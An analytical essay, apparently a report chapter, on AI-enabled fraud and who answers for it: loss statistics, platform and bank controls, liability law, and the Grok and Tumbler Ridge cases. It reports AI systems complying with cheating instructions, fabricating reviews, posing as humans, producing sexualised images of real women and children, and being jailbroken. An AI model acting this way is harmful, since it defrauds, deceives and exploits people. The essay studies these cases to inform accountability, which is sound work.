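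The $893 million includes the whole loss in each complaint, even if scammers used AI only for a profile picture and would have taken the money without it. So it doesn't measure the losses AI caused, either. Measuring those would require knowing what scammers would have earned with ordinary tools, which complaints can't show.

AI-related complaints involved about $40,000 each, almost twice the overall average of $20,700. This comparison can be misleading because investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, accounts for 71% of AI-related losses. Within investment fraud the averages are much closer, at about $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $119,000 overall.

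The rise in total reported losses is not, by itself, evidence that AI increased them. Losses grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, almost entirely before the release of ChatGPT, and by between 21% and 33% in each of the three years since. Complaints of phishing and spoofing fell from about 299,000 in 2023 to 192,000 in 2025, while AI was making such messages easier to write. AI may still have made losses higher than they would otherwise have been, but the FBI's tables have no AI figures from earlier years for comparison.

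Unreported fraud makes all of this less certain. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) compares the FBI's total with an estimate about seven times as high. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026), by Associated Press and Frontline reporters, puts reported scam losses at a record $15.9 billion and cites estimates of more than $500 billion a year. The gap between reported and estimated losses is much larger than the losses in the whole AI-related category.

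### Advertising, and people who ask ChatGPT for help

OpenAI's own cases give reasons not to overstate the importance of AI-written text. In Date Bait, targeted advertisements seem to have been a key reason men responded. OpenAI judges that how a scam is distributed plays a significant part in its success, however much AI it uses, but admits that its evidence is too fragmentary for reliable comparisons. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) adds that most of the scammers the company banned were fitting AI into existing methods, mainly to translate and to write messages faster.

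This is compatible with the experiments. Suppose an advertisement reaches 100,000 men and 1% of them reply. Better text might raise that share somewhat, but without the advertisement there would be nobody to persuade. The scammers then have 1,000 conversations to keep up, which would take 50 workers at 20 conversations each. With AI, they would need far fewer workers, which makes it affordable to talk to everyone who replied.

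Scammers can also use AI to help with advertising. The people running one investment scam, very likely from Nigeria, asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy people in Latin America through social media and had it check draft advertisements against a platform's rules.

Potential victims use the same tools. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. For every operation in that report, OpenAI saw ChatGPT correctly identify the scam for someone who asked.

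That comparison counts uses rather than money. One request from a scammer can produce a message for hundreds of people, far more than the one person protected when a worried user asks a question. The figure is also OpenAI's own estimate, and the company benefits if it is favourable. Above all, people ask only once they are suspicious. The FBI's Operation Level Up finds and warns victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud. Of those it contacted in 2025, 78% did not know they were being scammed, so most had no reason to ask a chatbot about it.

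### Controls outside the model

App stores review the software, the listing and the developer, so in principle they could have caught the studio GTG-15001 before its apps had any users, but they approved more than 20 of them. According to Anthropic, the studio had built the apps to hide their payment arrangements and their links to one another during review. A store that compared apps again after release, when customers were paying, would have had more evidence.

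Social platforms and messaging services can see the accounts, the advertisements and who contacts whom. The WhatsApp lead on the Poipet network shows that this information can expose a scam before the AI provider notices it. Bans are less decisive, because scammers can explain them away. After WhatsApp removed fake investment groups belonging to another Cambodian operation, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups. Someone who already trusts an "investment expert" may believe that, so a ban works best if the platform also tells the group's members why it removed the group.

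The same operation had found its targets by sending bulk text messages to American phone numbers. A phone company can notice thousands of similar messages from one source, but it can't see what happens after the recipient moves to WhatsApp. At least one of these messages reached an OpenAI investigator, so the filters did not catch everything. Some compounds are now testing AI that words each greeting differently, so phone companies have to rely less on wording and more on the number and pattern of messages. OpenAI's cases don't show how often phone companies block these messages.

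Email services can use AI to protect recipients. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet examine 363 phishing emails, and it detected 97% of them. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could have been as high as about 15%, which would be too high for everyday use. An email filter also can't help when a scam begins on a dating app.

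The best figures come from banks, which can stop money without seeing any of the conversation. The FBI asks them to freeze stolen funds through a process called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. In 2025 it used the process for 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%.

A bank account can also link victims who have no other connection. In March 2025, a buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account after an email that seemed to come from a title company. The account belonged to another scam victim, and the FBI had it frozen. When a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account the next month, the receiving bank questioned the transfer because of the earlier freeze, and the sending bank recalled it. A scammer can have AI write a different email for every victim, but a person has to open or borrow each new bank account.

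Freezes address only a small part of the problem. The 3,900 incidents are about 0.4% of the year's complaints, and the frozen money equals about 3% of reported losses. The process depends on a quick report, so it suits a company that discovers a forged invoice but not a romance scam victim who still believes the relationship is real. It also works poorly for cryptocurrency, which can move without passing through a bank that could freeze it. Cryptocurrency accounted for $7.2 billion of investment losses. Of 642 freeze requests for victims aged 60 or over, only 64 concerned investment or cryptocurrency scams, although investment fraud was by far that group's largest source of losses.

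Through Operation Level Up, the FBI warns people who don't know they are being defrauded. It notified 3,780 people in 2025 and estimates that they would otherwise have sent $226 million, or about $60,000 each. One man had been about to withdraw $750,000 from his pension. The estimated savings are less certain than the figures for frozen money, but the programme still shows that an outside warning can end a fraudulent relationship that no content filter would have flagged.

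Payment delays rely on the same idea. In October 2024, Britain allowed banks to hold a suspicious transfer for up to 72 hours longer, which gives staff time to call the customer. Scammers prepare for these calls. The Poipet network told victims to keep their chats secret and to act before a bonus expired. In another case, which OpenAI calls "False Witness", scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams. They made bogus confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking help, and one linked website impersonated the FBI's complaint centre. A delay therefore does little unless somebody uses it to persuade the customer not to pay.

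Under reimbursement rules that Britain's Payment Systems Regulator introduced in the same month, the sending and receiving banks split the cost of refunding most people tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000. This gives the receiving bank a reason to watch its own customers. If the holiday-house fraudster collected his deposits by domestic transfer, his bank would owe half of every refund and would benefit from asking why a new account was taking money from dozens of strangers. The rules don't cover transfers abroad or money that victims move to their own cryptocurrency accounts, so they would do much less against the compounds.

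## Who answers for the harm: the user, the provider or both

Britain makes banks pay for frauds committed by others because banks are well placed to stop them. No comparable rule divides the losses from the holiday-house fraud between the man and the company whose model answered enquiries for him. He never read most of the messages, the company did not know the house was invented, and nobody can fine or imprison a model. If the man has already spent the deposits, his victims may have nobody to recover their money from.

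### Where responsibility can go missing

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a version of this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the traditional view that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary machine can do both, or can pass the responsibility to an operator who has the manual. But a machine that learns keeps changing its own rules as it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be blamed for some of the harm they cause.

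In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame whoever was nearest the controls, even if that person had little real control. She compared these operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers, because blaming them protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised.

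The holiday-house fraudster can't use either argument. He did not foresee each lie his agent told, but he chose a goal that required lies. Someone who hires a burglar is no less guilty for not knowing which window the burglar will use. The philosopher Sven Nyholm made a similar argument in 2018 about self-driving cars and military robots. He argued that these machines pursue goals that people set, under people's supervision, so responsibility lies with the people who direct them and can stop them.

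Even when the user is fully responsible for a fraud, a provider that ignored clear warnings could share the blame, just as two bank robbers can each be fully to blame for one robbery. Blaming the user also does nothing for the victims if the police can't find him. For hybrid actors with a criminal goal, the accountability gap is therefore mostly practical. Matthias's deeper problem, whether anyone can fairly be held responsible, arises when the user's goal was innocent and the agent chose a dishonest way to reach it.

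### How delegation changes what people ask for

People may also behave worse when they can hand work over to software. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had software do it for them.

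Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they wrote a rule telling the software what to report for each number. The share fell to about half when they trained the software by choosing one of three sets of examples, and to about 15% when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they behaved almost exactly like the people in the first study.

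Köbis and colleagues counted any dial setting even one notch short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, which makes the dial result look more extreme than it is. Still, between a third and a half of those who cheated this way cheated as much as they could, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

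People cheated most when they used the dial, which also leaves the weakest evidence of intent. An honest person might set it to maximum profit, whereas a rule that reports every rolled one as a six is close to a written confession.

Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write plain-language instructions for a human agent and a machine agent. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. But when the instructions called for full cheating, the compliance rate was 42% for human agents and 93% for GPT-4, even though the humans earned a bonus for obeying. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, the rates were 26% and 61%.

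The same intentions can therefore produce more than twice as much cheating when a machine carries them out. Human assistants who refuse to cheat are a safeguard, but people working with AI need fewer human assistants. Adding warnings to the models' instructions helped, but most models still usually cheated in the die game unless the warning flatly prohibited false reports and came at the end of the user's message. A fraudster would not add such a warning, so the provider would have to insert it.

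The stakes were tiny, at most 60 cents in the die game, and newer models may refuse more often than GPT-4 did. But the dial result doesn't depend on a model's behaviour, because simple algorithms did the reporting. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (2025) found that people behaved about as generously towards a language model whether another player had chosen to delegate to it or it had taken over at random. That is mildly reassuring about how people respond to delegation by others, but it doesn't show how people behave when they themselves delegate.

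### Whether a user can blame the AI

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule, passed as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee lists the state's labour federation as a supporter of the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet as opponents.

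Defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or point to somebody else's fault. These defences do not help the holiday-house fraudster, since anyone can foresee that people will lose their deposits on a house that does not exist. They might help an honest landlord who told an AI agent to fill his empty weeks and later found that it had invented guest reviews. If a court accepts that neither he nor the provider could have expected this, Matthias's responsibility gap remains.

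The rule does little to stop a provider from arguing that someone else was at fault, which is the argument it is most likely to make. If a victim sues over the holiday house, the provider can blame the man without claiming that its model acted autonomously. AB 316 expressly allows evidence of another person's fault.

AB 316 covers civil claims, but criminal law has long dealt with people who act through others. Someone who uses a child or a deceived courier to commit a crime is guilty as if they had committed it themselves. US federal law similarly punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they performed it directly. When someone uses software to commit a crime, the prosecutor has to prove the user's intent, not the software's.

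### When a provider aids a user's wrong

In March 2026, the US Supreme Court narrowed one way of holding a service responsible for its customers. Record companies had won more than a billion dollars from Cox, an internet provider whose subscribers shared pirated music. The Court unanimously rejected the judgment, as Mann explains in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*. It held that a provider is liable for contributing to a customer's copyright infringement only if it intends its service to be used that way, and that knowing customers will infringe is not enough. A plaintiff can prove intent by showing that the company actively encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it.

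If courts applied this test to AI, a service such as Kriminal.ai, which sold jailbroken access to criminals, would probably be liable. The provider of a general chatbot usually would not be, because its model has many lawful uses and the provider tries to discourage harmful ones. Cox had likewise repeatedly discouraged infringement, which counted in its favour.

The ruling covers only copyright, but the law firm Knobbe Martens sees potential implications for generative AI, and Mann can imagine lawyers citing it in disputes over AI systems that go wrong. A plaintiff could reply that Cox only carried data, while a model writes the fraudulent contract. That difference affects how much the provider contributed, but the Court's test is about what the provider intended.

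Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the outcome but would have allowed for liability under the ordinary law of aiding and abetting. Aiding and abetting is also hard to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack by failing to remove the group's content, although they knew the group used their services.

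A rule under which knowledge alone creates no liability helps safety by letting a provider investigate its users without fearing that what it finds will make it an accomplice. However, the rule also lets a provider discover a harmful user and do nothing without becoming liable.

### Product liability and Section 230

Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It does not protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the information. A chatbot composes its answers, so they seem to fall outside the protection. The company still has a part in writing an answer even if, as providers can argue, the user's request shaped it. During oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch raised the possibility that AI-generated text might not qualify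 for protection, but the Supreme Court decided the case without settling the question.

Even if Section 230 does not protect the provider, a plaintiff still needs a legal claim, such as product liability. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a 14-year-old user's suicide proceed against Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots. She allowed the claims only to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Under that distinction, a missing age check could be a defect, but a persuasive rental contract probably could not.

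Free speech is another possible defence. In a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses. American product liability law generally has a similar limit. The victims of a shooting might therefore have a claim, while the holiday-house victims would not, because they lost only money.

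### What the AI safety laws count as harm

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some misuse by users. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. These include the risk of a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, even if a person asks for it.

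For cyberattacks and theft, the definition requires the model to act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Supervised hybrid actors therefore fall outside that part of the law, however much they steal. The Chinese spies' attack would not have met the definition, because they approved every important step. The attack Google described, in which nobody supervised the intrusion, might have met it if the damage had been large enough. This requirement makes sense in a law about losing control of AI, but it excludes the main way people have used agents for crime so far.

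New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version largely follows SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, instead of SB 53's 15 days. Neither law lets a fraud victim sue the developer.

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include deliberate misuse, though ordinary fraud is usually far too small to count. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, so an agent posing as Maria from the booking desk would break the rules. But the Act provides no compensation for the agent's victims, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability.

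### Grok and the images its users requested

In late December 2025, users of X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to put women from other people's photos into bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok often posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that showed children.

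X put the responsibility on users, announcing that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. There is a reasonable argument for this, since the user picked the woman, wanted the image and knew that she had not agreed to it. People have also long made such images with ordinary editing software without anyone blaming the software's maker. The argument applies most strongly to users who jailbroke Grok, because they knew they were overriding a refusal.

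But someone who uploads an image already has it, while Grok's users supplied a photo and a few words, and Grok made the image. They didn't need the skill that limits how many people can make a convincing fake by hand. X also controlled both the tool and the platform where the images appeared, so it could see the problem growing. It first restricted image generation on X to paying users and then, in mid-January, said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. These changes suggest it could have acted sooner.

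Regulators could investigate X without deciding whether it shared its users' aims. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation in January 2026 into whether X had met its duties to protect people from illegal content, and the European Commission opened one later that month. Such duties suit the Grok case better than the *Cox* test, under which a service with plenty of lawful uses can know about the harm and still escape liability. The users are still guilty under this approach, but when thousands of anonymous people in many countries each make a few images, prosecuting users alone would miss nearly all of them.

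### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, before killing herself. Six of the victims died at her former school. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence and banned it, but had not told the police. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports the province's allegation that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that OpenAI's leaders overruled them.

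Nobody has established that the shooter needed ChatGPT's help, so it is unclear whether the two were a hybrid actor. The case matters for the accountability gap because the provider had noticed a dangerous user and enforced its policy, but the only result was that her account was closed.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts it as the 38th case filed in the California court over the shooting and lists eight claims, none of which has been tested in court. Four of the claims concern safeguards that providers commonly use.

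| Claim | What the province alleges | What the court would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn police | Reviewers saw a credible risk and leaders declined to report it | Whether a therapist's duty extends to an AI provider |
| Negligent entrustment | OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to a user it had banned | Whether a company can "entrust" a chatbot to someone, as it might a car |
| Aiding and abetting | OpenAI kept supplying the service despite what it knew | Whether it had actual knowledge and intent |
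| Negligent undertaking | OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly | Whether the authorities or the public relied on this |

The duty to warn comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case in which a patient told his psychotherapist that he intended to kill a woman, and later did. OpenAI denies that it has a therapist's special duty, which applies when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the shooter grew frustrated with the safer replies, said she would switch to another AI tool and then used ChatGPT over 90% less.

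Those refusals support both sides. They suggest that the model often did what it was trained to do, but 1,800 refusals to one person are also a warning in a way that a single refusal could not be. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of ignoring such warnings, and OpenAI accuses them of quoting the conversations selectively. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a judge has ordered the conversations made public, so outsiders will be able to assess some of this.

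The main objection to a duty to warn is the number of innocent people it would affect. Suppose 100 of a billion users are planning an attack, and a provider identifies 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every 100,000 other users. It would send the police about 10,090 names, of which roughly one in 112 would belong to someone planning an attack. The rest would include novelists and people with intrusive thoughts, and some people who need help would stop talking about their problems. If human review cut the false flags to one in a million, about one name in 12 would belong to an attacker, which could justify a careful police visit but not an arrest.

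In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is weaker for Tumbler Ridge, where employees had already reviewed and discussed the shooter's account. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would report such an account under its revised rules, so it evidently considers this kind of reporting workable.

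A duty to report seems reasonable if it is limited to cases where a trained reviewer finds a credible threat to life. But it would give providers a reason to employ fewer reviewers, because they would only have to report the threats that reviewers found. The duty would therefore have to come with a minimum standard for monitoring. It would also need to protect providers that report in good faith from lawsuits by people they wrongly suspected.

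### People who did not choose to take part

Some people in a hybrid actor never agreed to its goal. *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes a Russian influence campaign in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators set up a Social Research Center, which claimed to study the region's Indian diaspora, and recruited local people to do the research. OpenAI believes these employees did not know who they worked for. Much of what the centre published was the employees' original work, while the operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

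The researchers made the front credible, much as the gig workers did in the dating-app network, but they are not responsible for propaganda they knew nothing about. Their honesty also made the centre harder to expose. A reviewer who checked their articles would have found real research, and an interviewer would have heard sincere denials of any link to Russia. In a separate Iranian campaign, operators used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. The editors may also have helped unknowingly, but they had more chance to find out, because an editor can ask a new contributor for a video call or references.

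Workers in scam compounds often know that they are committing fraud but can't safely refuse. OpenAI reported that the Poipet network used ChatGPT to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and work permits. Some users also discussed whether people trafficked into scam work could face criminal charges. OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances.

The law offers some protection to workers who are forced to commit these crimes. The Council of Europe's convention on trafficking requires countries to make it possible not to punish trafficking victims for crimes they were compelled to commit, and England and Wales have a statutory defence for some of these offences. But a worker must still persuade the police that he was a captive, and the records are in his bosses' accounts. Elish's crumple zone describes his position well, because the victim of the crime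 spoke to him and the police find him in a raid, while those who set the quotas may be in another country.

A provider can help by treating records of debts and escape attempts as evidence of trafficking when it shares information with the authorities. If it passes on only a list of accounts that sent scam messages, the captives will look like the culprits. A liability rule that punishes "the user" also wrongly blames captives unless it takes into account who chose the goal and who was free to leave.

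### One fraud under three liability rules

In another invented version of the holiday-house fraud, 1,000 landlords use one provider's model to run their lettings, and the provider earns $10 from each, or $10,000 in total. One landlord is the fraudster, who takes $40,000 in deposits. Checking that each house exists would cost the provider $4,000 and expose him halfway through, cutting the loss to $20,000. The police rarely catch such people, so victims get back an average of 5% of their money from him.

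Under the first rule, only the user is liable. Under the second, only the provider is liable, and it refunds every deposit. Under the shared rule, the provider refunds a quarter and the man owes the rest.

| Rule | Does the provider check? | Deposits lost | Expected refunds | Provider's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User only | No | $40,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Provider only | Yes | $20,000 | $20,000 | $24,000 |
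| Shared | Yes | $20,000 | $6,000 | $9,000 |

If only the user is liable, the provider has no financial reason to spend $4,000 on checks that would save victims $20,000. The user has a reason to behave only if he expects to be caught. This rule blames the right person but does almost nothing for the victims.

If only the provider is liable, it makes the checks, but its costs exceed what it earns from all the landlords. It would have to charge each landlord at least $14 more or stop serving them, so honest landlords would pay for the fraud. The man would owe his victims nothing, so only criminal law would deter him. He might have friends pose as victims and claim refunds for deposits they never really paid.

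The shared rule does better here because the provider makes the checks and still earns $1,000 from the landlords. But this depends on the provider's share. Below 20%, the provider saves money by skipping the checks, and above 30%, it loses money on landlords and has to raise prices or leave the market. A legislature would have to know these figures to set the share correctly, and they would differ for every kind of fraud.

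Courts could avoid that problem by making the provider pay its quarter only if it skipped a reasonable check. Skipping the check would then cost the provider $10,000 and doing it only $4,000, so the provider would check and still make money. The drawback is that if the provider had checked, victims could recover only from the man, about $1,000 of their $20,000. Courts would also have to decide which checks are reasonable. They should judge a provider by what it could have found at a sensible cost, because judging it only by what it knew would reward it for not looking.

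None of these rules can make a provider pay if the man runs an open-weight model on his own computer, because no company is checking his listings. He would still need somewhere to receive the deposits, so the bank might be the only business that could stop the fraud or share its cost.
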